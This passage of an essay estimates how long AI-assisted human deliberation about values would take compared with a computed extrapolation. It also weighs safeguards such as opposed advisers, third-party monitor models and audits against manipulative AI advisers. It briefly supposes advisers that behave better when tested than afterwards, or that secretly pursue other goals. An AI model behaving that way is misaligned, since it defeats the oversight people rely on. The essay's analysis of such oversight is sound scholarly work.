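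This works less well for values, because nobody can check whether a moral conclusion is accurate. The adviser could also behave better during the test than afterwards. So observers may be able to tell that a type of adviser often misleads people, but not that a particular conversation with a much more knowledgeable AI was fair.

### A decision made without AI in the room

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, accepts AI help in ethical deliberation, but only in what philosophers of science call the "context of discovery", where people come up with ideas and may use any source they like. Rivelli would keep AI out of the final decision, which belongs to the "context of justification", where people decide whether an idea is right.

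For a constitution, the process would go roughly as follows. Experts choose a guiding principle, such as caution about irreversible harm. An AI then drafts several competing proposals, each set out in definite steps that people can inspect. A different group debates the proposals without AI and may amend them or reject them all. Its members record their reasons and any dissent under their own names. Once a proposal is in force, officials must monitor its effects and revise or withdraw it if it doesn't work as expected.

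Rivelli considers the objection that the group would simply approve whatever the AI suggested. He answers that members have to compare several options and write an argument that doesn't depend on the AI. This should make careless approval harder, but if all the options share a flaw, comparing them won't reveal it. Members may also have learned most of what they know about the subject from the same AI, in which case it would have influenced them before they began deliberating.

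A more basic objection is that a good argument is good whoever produces it. Rivelli replies that an AI can display an argument but only a human can assert it, because asserting something means taking responsibility for it. That is a reasonable rule about accountability, but the person who takes responsibility may still have been misled.

The rule still suggests a useful test. A week after members' last conversation with an AI, organisers could ask them to explain without help why they support a clause and what the best objection to it is. Members who can't do this have probably not adopted the reason as their own. The test would work best after members had also heard from an opponent of the clause, since someone who has heard only one side may still pass.

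### Safeguards and what they cost in time

The times below are rough judgements for assemblies that would otherwise spend two months deliberating with AI help.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed advisers | One-sided evidence | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Independent models | Mistakes that only one developer's models make | 2 weeks |
| Audits of advice | False claims, and advice that differs between groups | 2 weeks |
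| Control groups without AI | Any overall effect of using AI | 3 months |
| Waiting period | Changes of mind that don't last | 1 to 10 months |

Opposed advisers would make the case for each side. If a member spends ten hours with one adviser, giving the other an equal hearing takes ten more. Corrections reversed the effect of false arguments, which is a good sign. But the advisers need to be about equally capable, or the stronger one may win with the weaker case. Limiting both to human speed and length would help, although each would then need about three conversations to make as many claims as an unrestricted AI makes in one.

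A second model from another developer could check the first. *LLM Wardens (2026)* proposes having a third-party model oversee persuasive conversations. Such a check won't catch leanings that models from different companies share.

Auditors could check the facts quickly. If 1,000 members each had ten conversations containing 37 claims, they would hear 370,000 claims in total. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI to rate more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers well. Ten people spending ten minutes on each claim could check a random sample of 1,000 in about two working days. Finding omissions would take longer, because auditors would have to ask the adviser the same question in several ways and compare the answers.

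Publishing an audit might also protect people from a biased adviser. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. But someone could also discredit an honest adviser by falsely accusing it of bias, so people need auditors they can trust.

Control groups would deliberate with only human experts and printed material. Ireland's assembly needed five months for this, compared with the two months assumed here. With 1,000 people in each group, support for a clause would have to differ by about four and a half percentage points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance. The AI might have misled its users or given them facts the others lacked, so a gap alone wouldn't show which group was right. Organisers could then give the control group the AI's main arguments in writing, along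 with the best replies, and see whether the gap closed.

It would also be hard to keep AI out of the control groups. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so members would have to avoid them for five months, and their friends would still repeat what chatbots had told them. Waiting periods have the same problem. A three-month campaign full of AI messages doesn't work as a three-month wait, because the advisers can keep renewing the effect that the wait is meant to remove.

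Judging by the 2025 results, a month of waiting would still leave over a third of the effect on political opinions. Ten months would remove most of it but would more than double the time needed for a six-month charter. A faster option is to let a temporary charter take effect and require a second vote after a year. Most of the effect of the original conversations should be gone by then, and voters will have seen how the rules work. This fails if those in power can keep persuading people in the meantime, or if the charter allows something irreversible.

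Organisers could run the other safeguards alongside the control groups, so everything except the wait would add about three months. The wait would add another month, so the six-month charter would take ten months. An irreversible charter with a five-year trial could include all these safeguards without taking longer.

Not every use of AI needs all of these checks. For example, the rewording assistant that Argyle and colleagues tested did not change participants' policy positions. Organisers could allow help with translation and wording fairly freely, and keep the expensive checks for systems that argue about what people should choose.

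### Persuasion inside an extrapolation

A computed constitution doesn't avoid this problem, even though nobody lobbies the simulated people. CEV depends on what people would want if they "knew more", so somebody has to decide what they learn. A simulated person who reads a book a week for fifty years would read 2,600 books, a tiny fraction of those that exist. The designers choose the books, or the method of choosing them, and also which objections people hear before making up their minds. Presenting the material in a different order may produce different values, as may idealising a person in a different way.

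Letting the simulated people choose for themselves wouldn't solve the problem, because their choices would still depend on a library's search tool and on the friends and teachers they started with, whom the designers had also modelled. If an AI selected their reading, it would have more power over them than any chatbot has over a voter, because they couldn't leave the simulation to ask someone else.

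The designers could select for persuasion by accident when they look for agreement. Suppose they try 100 reading lists. The simulated people remain divided after reading 98 of them, but agree after reading the other two, which include a false argument that hardly anyone can resist. Designers who treat agreement as a sign of success will pick one of those two. The more lists they try, the more likely they are to find such an argument. In the same essay, Dai warned that AI systems trying to work out what people most want could end up searching for inputs that make human values go wrong.

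Simulation does make some safeguards much faster. The designers could reverse the order of the arguments, remove one, or add an adviser who argues the other side, and then compare the results. At 1,000 times normal speed, a ten-month waiting period would take about seven hours. Members of the control groups also couldn't secretly use a chatbot. If the same constitution won under reading lists written by people who disagree, that would be good evidence that no single list had produced it.

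These tests are reliable only if simulated people respond to persuasion as real people do, and current models don't. Most agents in the South Korean reactor simulations switched sides when an opposing argument appeared under their own name. Designers who relied on agents like these might reject a sound reading list because of a weakness only the agents have, or approve one that would mislead real people. Designers would therefore have to repeat at least some of the tests on living people, at normal speed.

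Living people also have to accept the result, and they will probably ask an AI to explain it. Records of thousands of people's simulated reactions will show which arguments persuade people to accept the draft, whether or not it is good. Whoever explains the draft to the public should therefore have no access to those records, and the draft's opponents should have as much time and computing power as its supporters.

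## Put the two timetables side by side

AI may speed up some parts of a deliberation a hundredfold and others hardly at all. If the stages follow one another, the whole takes

total time = *t*<sub>1</sub>/*k*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>/*k*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where each *t* is the time a stage takes without AI and each *k* is its speed-up factor. The slow stages soon make up most of the total, so the part of a job that nobody can accelerate limits how fast the whole can get. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

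Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used the idea to argue against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to be done in sequence. He thought designers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The computer would then run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the other work.

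### A hundred years of deliberation

Suppose people would need 100 years without AI to agree on a permanent constitution far from anything they would accept today. They would spend 60 years on inquiry (finding facts and testing arguments), 25 on institutional cycles of drafting, voting and review, and 15 on changing what they care about. All the figures are illustrative, and the assumption that AI makes inquiry 100 times faster is generous, since sifting arguments may go only 2 to 20 times faster.

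| Stage | Without AI | Speed-up factor | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 60 years | 100 | 0.6 years |
| Institutional cycles | 25 years | 3 | 8.3 years |
| Personal change | 15 years | 1 | 15 years |
| Total | 100 years | about 4 | about 24 years |

The overall gain is about fourfold. Averaging the factors, weighted by the years each applies to, would wrongly give 61-fold. With AI help, inquiry takes only seven months, so speeding it up further could save at most seven months. Raising the factor for institutions from 3 to 4 would save two years. Even if AI cut the time for both inquiry and institutions to zero, the 15 years of personal change would remain, so the gain would be less than sevenfold.

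Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, did a similar calculation for a three-year research project. They assumed 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. If cognitive work were 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months. The waiting would still take three months, but its share of the total would rise from 8 percent to 83 percent. With the twofold speed-ups they consider realistic for current AI, the project would take 19.5 months.

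They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these factors. Nearly all thought the high factors were overestimates for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Far more people would have to absorb a constitution, and most of them haven't made the subject their career.

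Some delays are easier to shorten than the time a cell takes to grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite findings that peer review takes 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Other delays come from rules. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19 took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice. Institutions could therefore exceed the factor of 3 where a delay protects nobody.

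### Using the time for more inquiry

The calculation assumes that people want to finish the same amount of inquiry sooner, but they might prefer to do more of it. Gustafson made this objection about computers in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). At Sandia National Laboratories, programs that spent 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their time on sequential work ran more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's law would have limited the speedup to about 110 to 200 times. The programs exceeded that limit because the researchers gave the larger machine larger problems, and the sequential part hardly grew.

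People could likewise spend six years on inquiry with AI instead of seven months. They would complete 600 years' worth of inquiry and finish after 29 years. The same process would take 640 years without AI, so by this measure the gain is 22-fold. This comparison fits better with reading "10,000 years" as a budget for deliberation than as a forecast.

But personal change may take longer with more inquiry, unlike the sequential work in Gustafson's computer programs, which stayed about the same when the problem grew. Ten times as much inquiry might lead to conclusions much further from people's present values. If personal change also took ten times as long, it alone would take 150 years, and the gain would fall back to less than fivefold.

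### The computed route

Now suppose programmers try to compute the same constitution by simulating the 100 years. As before, they simulate 10,000 people a hundred times over.

| Stage | Time | Needed on the deliberative route? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5 years | No |
| Data | 1 year | No |
| Run | 2 years | No |
| Programmers' checks | 5 years | No |
| People work through the result | 15 years | Yes |
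| Adoption | 6 years | Yes |
| Total | 34 years | |

The programmers spend four years checking the extrapolation by repeating it from two other starting procedures, and one year looking for errors. People then need the same 15 years of personal change as before, because the constitution is just as far from their present values whoever worked it out. If anything, 15 years is optimistic, since the earlier checking schedule allowed ten years for a reflection half as long. Adoption takes about six years, the minimum for an irreversible charter.

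The run takes two of the 34 years, or six counting the repeats, so infinitely fast chips would still leave 28 years. Two years is reasonable even for a project that has to share the world's chips. If computing capacity only doubled each year, it would be 64 times as large after the six years of specification and data collection, and a project with a fiftieth of the chips could then finish the run in about a year and a half. If programmers had to simulate everyone, the run could take thousands of years and would be the longest stage, but anyone facing that would probably give up on the computation.

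Computation saves much less than the 100 years it simulates, because both routes need personal change and adoption. It mainly replaces inquiry, which AI has already cut to seven months for the deliberators. It also saves about two years of institutional cycles, in which living people would try out and revise drafts during deliberation. But it adds 13 years of specification, data collection, running and checking, so with these inputs deliberation finishes ten years earlier.

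The computed route is faster if AI speeds up inquiry by less than about 5.6 times. Deliberators need 23.3 years for everything besides inquiry, so they exceed the computed route's 34 years if inquiry takes more than 10.7. The 5.6 threshold is well within the range of plausible speedups for sifting arguments, so the evidence so far doesn't settle which route is faster for a distant result.

### Changing one input at a time

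Each row below changes one thing about the starting case.

| What changes | Deliberation | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 years | 34 years |
| AI speeds up inquiry only twofold | 53 years | 34 years |
| Personal change takes 50 years | 59 years | 69 years |
| Specification takes 1 year | 24 years | 30 years |
| Stages overlap | 21 years | 28 years |
| People defer to AI about values | 9 years | 19 years |
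| The finish line is a temporary constitution | 10 months to 3½ years | 8 years |

The twofold case slightly overstates the computation's advantage, because deciding what "wiser" means is also inquiry, and an AI that was little help to the deliberators would probably be little help to the programmers either. But even if the specification took ten years instead of five, the computation would finish 14 years before the deliberation.

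Slower personal change delays both routes equally, so the gap between them stays at ten years, though it becomes a smaller share of the total time. If Torges is right that this change takes about a lifetime, that is a reason to expect both routes to be slow, but not to expect deliberation to be faster.

The stages in each timetable can overlap. Deliberators can inquire, try out drafts and change their values during the same 15 years, then spend six more years on final adoption. Programmers can collect data while they write the specification, and finish their checks while people study the result, but people would then risk spending years on a result that fails the checks.

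EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes an objection that making the world safe enough for reflection would already require irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Neither timetable includes the time needed to make the world safe.

**Deference.** If people accept an AI's answer about values without changing their own values first, both routes become 15 years shorter. If AI systems also made the institutional decisions, deliberation would take only the seven months of inquiry. The computed route would still take 13 years, unless the AI could write and check the specification faster. But this complete handoff would leave little human deliberation to compare with the computed route.

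Bentham's Bulldog counts speed among the main reasons for a handoff, but sets conditions that take time to meet. The AI should first show good judgement on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people should then make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it for a while. If those trials took three and five years (invented figures), a handoff expected to take seven months would take more than eight and a half years. But the trials could run while programmers wrote the specification, so they might not delay the computed route at all. People might still not defer to a well-tested AI, since Bentham's Bulldog also expects that they might not believe moral answers that differ from their own.

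**A modest goal.** A temporary charter takes ten months with the safeguards against persuasion, or about three and a half years if people first need to deliberate with AI advisers for three years. Computing a draft close to people's present views takes seven and a half years, and adopting it takes another five months.

People deliberating with AI help could also reach a distant goal in short stages. In the essay on bootstrapping, Forethought suggests that a country leading in AI could pause development for a month, extend the pause by another month if its leaders needed more time, and then perhaps by several months. Nobody would have to estimate the whole timetable in advance. Computing humanity's values is harder to split into stages, because people can't use a half-finished specification.

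### Three scenarios

| Scenario | Deliberation | Computation | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation much faster | 239 years | 19 years | People accept a distant result on trust, but would need 150 years to reach it themselves |
| About equal | 33 years | 34 years | AI speeds up inquiry only sixfold |
| Deliberation faster | 10 months to 3½ years | 8 years | People can judge a temporary constitution without changing their values |

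The scenario that favours computation assumes 1,000 years of unaided deliberation, divided in the same proportions as the 100 years. The simulation can still finish within two years if computing capacity keeps growing, because at 1,000 times normal speed it would take one year. People accept the result without working through it, so only adoption and the programmers' 13 years are left.

This assumption is a little odd, because people who trusted a computation that much might also trust AI advisers. If they did, deliberation would take 89 years instead of 239. Computation would still be more than four times faster, but its advantage would now come from avoiding most of the 83 years of institutional cycles. It would lose much of that advantage if people wanted to live under several versions of the computed constitution before making one permanent.

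The middle scenario is the least stable, because small changes to uncertain inputs change which route finishes first. One rejection by the Last Judge would add at least 12 years to the computed route, because the specification, run and checks would have to be repeated. A specification that took only one year would instead put the computed route three years ahead. The case for deliberation with a temporary constitution depends less on these inputs. Even with a one-year specification, the computed route would take about four years, longer than the slower of the two deliberative estimates.

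### How "months" and "thousands of years" can both be right

Published guesses about the length of a long reflection differ widely, partly because people assume different amounts of unaided deliberation. The EA Forum page lists the philosopher Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" alongside Wei Dai's "thousands or millions of years". With the same proportions and speed-up factors, ten times as much deliberation also takes ten times as long with AI.

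People who agree on the starting figure and on how good AI will be can still get very different answers. Suppose the reflection would take 10,000 years without AI, in the same proportions as before, and AI makes inquiry 10,000 times faster. The table assumes that people who defer let an AI they already trust make both the judgements about values and the institutional decisions.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI, if people go through it themselves | With AI, if people defer completely |
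|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 6,000 years | 7 months | 7 months |
| Institutional cycles | 2,500 years | 833 years | None |
| Personal change | 1,500 years | 1,500 years | None |
| Total | 10,000 years | about 2,300 years | 7 months |

Forethought's range, from months to thousands of years, depends on the same choice about deferring to AI. Better AI wouldn't narrow the gap between the two figures, because inquiry takes seven months in both. Anyone who favors the shorter figure has to argue that it's acceptable for people to skip the other stages, which is mostly a claim about what makes a decision their own.

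## Decide how much weight speed deserves

The two timetables don't measure how much a faster finish is worth. If the faster route is at least as reliable as the slower one, and people regard its result as their own decision, the faster route is the better choice. With the starting figures for a distant constitution, deliberation finishes ten years before the computation, so anyone who also trusts deliberation more has no reason to wait for the computation. The choice is harder when the faster route is more likely to go wrong. It then depends on how much people lose each year they wait and how bad a mistake would be.

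### What waiting could cost

Some decisions may have to be made faster than people can make them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Bentham's Bulldog worries about threats that would require a response before any human could decide on one.

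Rivals may not wait either. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a country stopped for five years to think about its values, another country might settle the question before it finished.

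Delay also leads to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

But the harm from waiting depends on what is delayed. A pause in AI development might delay a cancer drug, whereas postponing a decision about distant galaxies doesn't. If an attack requires a response within milliseconds, people need an AI that can defend them, but they can give it that job without asking it what humanity should do with the future. The case for speed is therefore strong for emergency measures but weak for a final specification of humanity's values.

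### Handing decisions to AI systems

Speed is only one of Bentham's Bulldog's three reasons for a handoff. The others are that AI could become much more intelligent than people and much more virtuous, since developers can aim for good character and evolution did not. The handoff should wait until the AI meets six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that it isn't secretly pursuing other goals.
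2. It is good at philosophy, perhaps in the judgement of professional philosophers.
3. It is willing to change its values in response to new evidence and doesn't want to lock them in.
4. Its preferences are consistent and change only for good reasons, which isn't yet true of current models.
5. It is intelligent enough for the decisions it takes over, and vastly more intelligent than people before it takes over most of them.
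6. It has come through the two trials already described, first on smaller decisions and then as an adviser.

The third condition makes the others harder to verify. If an AI's values will change as it reflects, tests of its present values are weaker evidence of what it will want in a century. People would have to trust the way it changes its mind, which raises the same difficulty as choosing an extrapolation procedure.

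Bentham's Bulldog also rejects the compromise in which AI systems advise and people keep a veto, arguing that giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would make him play worse. But a chess player has to move, so blocking a good move forces a worse one, while blocking a political decision often just postpones it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and that people veto half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a twentieth of the right ones. The veto then prevents five errors and delays about 50 good decisions, so it is worth having if an error does more than ten times as much harm as a delay. An error in an irreversible constitution very likely would. During a cyberattack, a veto would be useless because the damage would be done before anyone could review the decision.

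Keeping humans in control can also be risky, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process for people to take power back. Governments could also require the leading models from different companies to agree on a plan first. These safeguards help, but the legal process works only if the AI respects it, and models from different companies can share leanings.

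Wei Dai would prefer a long pause in AI development. In an online discussion of his disagreement with MacAskill, he said that if no pause happens, he would want AI advice on strategy perhaps even more than on philosophy, because he thinks people are terrible at both. He also thought AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. But different people's AI systems might give them very different answers, so AI-led reflection could split into several processes that disagree.

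### Mistakes that nobody can undo

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, people might have taken slavery with them if they had settled space a few hundred years ago, and might take factory farming if they did so today. Later generations on Earth can abolish what earlier ones set up, but nobody could easily recall settlers who were already thousands of light years away.

A mistake in moral theory could do as much harm as cruelty. Totalism, a view in population ethics, measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding, so anyone below the threshold lowers the total. Suppose the threshold is 5 and planners can choose between two populations.

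| Population | Value on totalism | Value on a critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion people with welfare 1 | 1,000 billion | −4,000 billion |
| 100 billion people with welfare 8 | 800 billion | 300 billion |

A totalist would choose the first population, which on the other view is far worse than an empty universe. An AI that acted irreversibly on either theory would have no later chance to discover that the other was right.

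*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of reflection with AI help might achieve more than people alone could in 1,000. One commenter objects that every step of reasoning might contain an error, so thinkers have to keep checking their conclusions against the world. This is harder when reflection is fast, because an AI that did a thousand years' worth of thinking in three years would have only three years of events to check it against.

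People may also want to choose their values themselves, even if an AI would choose equally well. Bentham's Bulldog answers that citizens already let representatives decide for them, and that most people care little about distant space. People could keep control of the solar system and let AI systems decide about the rest. This deal fits what people care about now, but if reflection would make them care about the rest, they would have given it away before finding out. Citizens can also vote their representatives out, so the comparison holds only for a handoff that people can reverse.

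### A break-even rule

The cost of waiting and the cost of error can go into one comparison. Let *r* be the share of the future's value that people lose with each year of waiting, and *T* the number of extra years the slower route takes. *E* is the share of value that the slower route saves by avoiding mistakes. The slower route is better if

*E* > 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

The right-hand side is the total loss from waiting. Nobody knows the yearly loss, so the two rates in this table only illustrate how much the total depends on it.

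| Extra years | Total loss at 0.2% a year | Total loss at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% |
| 220 | 36% | 89% |

The last row shows the 220-year gap in the scenario where computation takes 19 years and deliberation takes 239. Someone who accepts a loss of 1 percent a year would prefer to wait that long only if they thought the computation would ruin nearly everything.

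The rule also gives the longest delay worth accepting. Suppose that, before subtracting any loss from delay, the faster route would achieve 85 percent of the possible value and the slower one 95 percent. Then *E* is 1 − 0.85/0.95, or about 10.5 percent. That justifies waiting up to 11 years if the loss is 1 percent a year, or 55 years if it is 0.2 percent.

People disagree about *E* as well. Christiano once guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's value by about a fifth, while Dai thought they could easily reduce it by more than half. At 1 percent a year, a slower process that avoided all of that loss would be worth 22 extra years on Christiano's figure and 69 on Dai's. No process would avoid all of it, so these are upper limits.

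The yearly loss may not stay constant. If people dealt with the worst dangers first and it fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent after five years, the total loss over twenty years of waiting would be 6 percent instead of 18. This is the best argument for making the world safe before reflecting at length.

Someone who cares about authorship can add its value to the left-hand side. If a future that people chose for themselves is worth 5 percent more than the same future chosen for them, that is a further reason to wait even when both routes are equally accurate.

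### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste seems at first to favour haste. He assumed, conservatively, that each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people. On those figures, we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling space.

But that is a tiny share of the total, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, so the loss from unused stars is at most about a billionth of the total per year. Toby Ord writes, in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that people could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

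A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* applies Bostrom's argument to values. If launching a superintelligence with today's values could be a permanent catastrophe, a wise enough society would be willing to wait millennia before doing it.

Unused stars are only part of the yearly loss in the break-even rule, so the total may be more than a billionth. Waiting may also be dangerous, for instance if rivals build unsafe AI in the meantime. Bostrom argues that safety is worth more than haste, so his reasoning favors hurrying where waiting is the bigger danger.

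The importance of speed also depends on how much moral weight potential people have. Someone who thinks our duties are mainly to people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, has much more reason to hurry, since many of those alive today will die before a slow process ends. Bostrom accepts that on this view people would have to balance speed against safety.

### Who would enforce the wait?

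In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection could itself be dangerous. Many small choices by different people tend to go the same way, and within a few decades they can add up, without anyone planning it, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would therefore take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks this control would deserve to be called "world government".

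He also thinks it might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all change. They want to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Another defender would allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as reversal is possible in principle. The objection was that with enough effort people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so the rule would forbid hardly anything.

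Hanson is right that somebody has to decide which changes count as radical, and that this gives them a lot of power. But his objection is strongest against a period of reflection that lasts centuries and covers everything. He grants that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which is all that a temporary charter requires. Strong agreements between states might also hold competition back without a world government, and so might technology that made defence much easier than attack.

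The computed route also needs someone to prevent irreversible steps during the 34 years it takes in the starting case. If anything, this gives a central authority ten more years to entrench itself than the deliberation would.

Like a temporary constitution, a pause raises the question of whether it lapses or continues when people can't agree. If the pause lapsed unless an ordinary majority renewed it, a small group could neither prolong nor end it.

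### Pauses that extend themselves

MacAskill wrote up his idea of short, renewable pauses while replying to Dai. In Forethought's essay on bootstrapping, he starts with a danger he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. This could lead to permanent rule even if nobody planned it at the start. He hopes reflection can grow in the same way, with each short pause giving leaders enough time and advice to see whether they need a longer one.

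The length of each extension greatly affects how long a pause is likely to last. Suppose leaders have a 90 percent chance of agreeing to each extension, independently of the others. If they extend a one-month pause by a month at a time, they have to agree 11 times for it to last a year, which gives it a 31 percent chance. If each extension is twice as long as the period before it, they have a 73 percent chance of agreeing to the three extensions that bring the total to 15 months. They have a 43 percent chance of agreeing to eight, which would cover the 24 years of the deliberative timetable. Monthly extensions would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

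Long extensions commit leaders for years before they can reconsider, which is how Hanson's permanent regime might begin. A country also can't extend a pause far on its own. MacAskill thinks the leading country could plausibly stop for a month and keep its lead, but 15 months is longer than the lead Amodei describes, so its rivals would have to join the pause before then.

### Letting AI systems compete while people think

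Christiano has suggested separating deliberation from competition instead of stopping competition. Two rival groups would each have an AI that earns money, defends the group and gathers resources useful for many purposes. The people in each group would work out what they want at their own pace, then tell their AI what to do with the resources. If this worked, it would reduce the yearly loss from waiting, because a group that thought slowly wouldn't fall behind.

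It would work only if the AI systems were loyal and about equally capable. They would also have to protect people from each other's persuasion, which is hard because people need to hear outside arguments to deliberate well. Some bargains also have to be made early, because two groups that don't know which will be stronger have a good reason to promise each other fair treatment. If their AI systems advance quickly while they talk, it may become obvious which group will be stronger, and that group will have less reason to promise anything.

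Competition also puts some bad ideas at a disadvantage. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives the example of Japan, whose period of near-isolation from the outside world led to no great advance in knowledge. One example can't show that isolation was the cause. Christiano shares some of the worry and suggests keeping safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

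He had in mind a deliberation of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted this might be unrealistic. He thought people would more likely make some agreements very quickly, so that those who took decades over the rest wouldn't lose out.

### Using the computation for less

An extrapolation could also be used only to provide a breathing space, with the AI preventing disasters while people decide everything else. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the first version of CEV should be slow to say yes and listen carefully for no. But if specification and data collection take six years, as in the earlier illustration, people would have to survive those six years before the breathing space began. A coarse model might take less time, but a pause or a limited AI built for defence could probably start sooner.

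Using the extrapolation only as advice has fewer problems. In the starting case, programmers finish checking it after 13 years and the deliberation takes about 24, so the deliberators could start without it and still have about 11 years to consider its result. If it predicted that they would regret a clause, they could look for the reason and postpone the clause if they found none. They wouldn't need the Last Judge's yes-or-no verdict, because nothing would happen automatically.

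Deliberators can still give advice too much weight. If they know a prediction is coming, they might stop thinking and wait for it. Organisers could ask them to record their own conclusions before seeing the prediction, which would also show how often the two agree.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

These options need very different amounts of time, and they don't all require AI development to stop.

| Option | Time it needs | What has to wait |
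|---|---|---|
| First step of a renewable pause | 1 month | Development of the most advanced AI |
| Temporary charter | 10 months to 3½ years | Irreversible steps |
| AI systems compete while people deliberate | 10 years to a generation | The final use of the resources |
| Extrapolation as a breathing space | About 6 years before it can start | Anything too dangerous to survive without it |
| Extrapolation as advice | 13 years, alongside a deliberation | Nothing extra |

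The nearest real example is much shorter. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay therefore has the form of MacAskill's renewable pause, but a company is using it for engineering rather than public deliberation. Amodei doesn't see it as a step towards stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down.

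The six-week delay is longer than MacAskill's first month, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found a median postponement of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

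Limiting what companies do with a finished model might gain more time. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The group expects that this practice, if continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five, which is at most half of the ten months that a temporary charter needs.

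Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more welcoming but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. There is no way yet to enforce a slowdown across all the leading developers, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop one.
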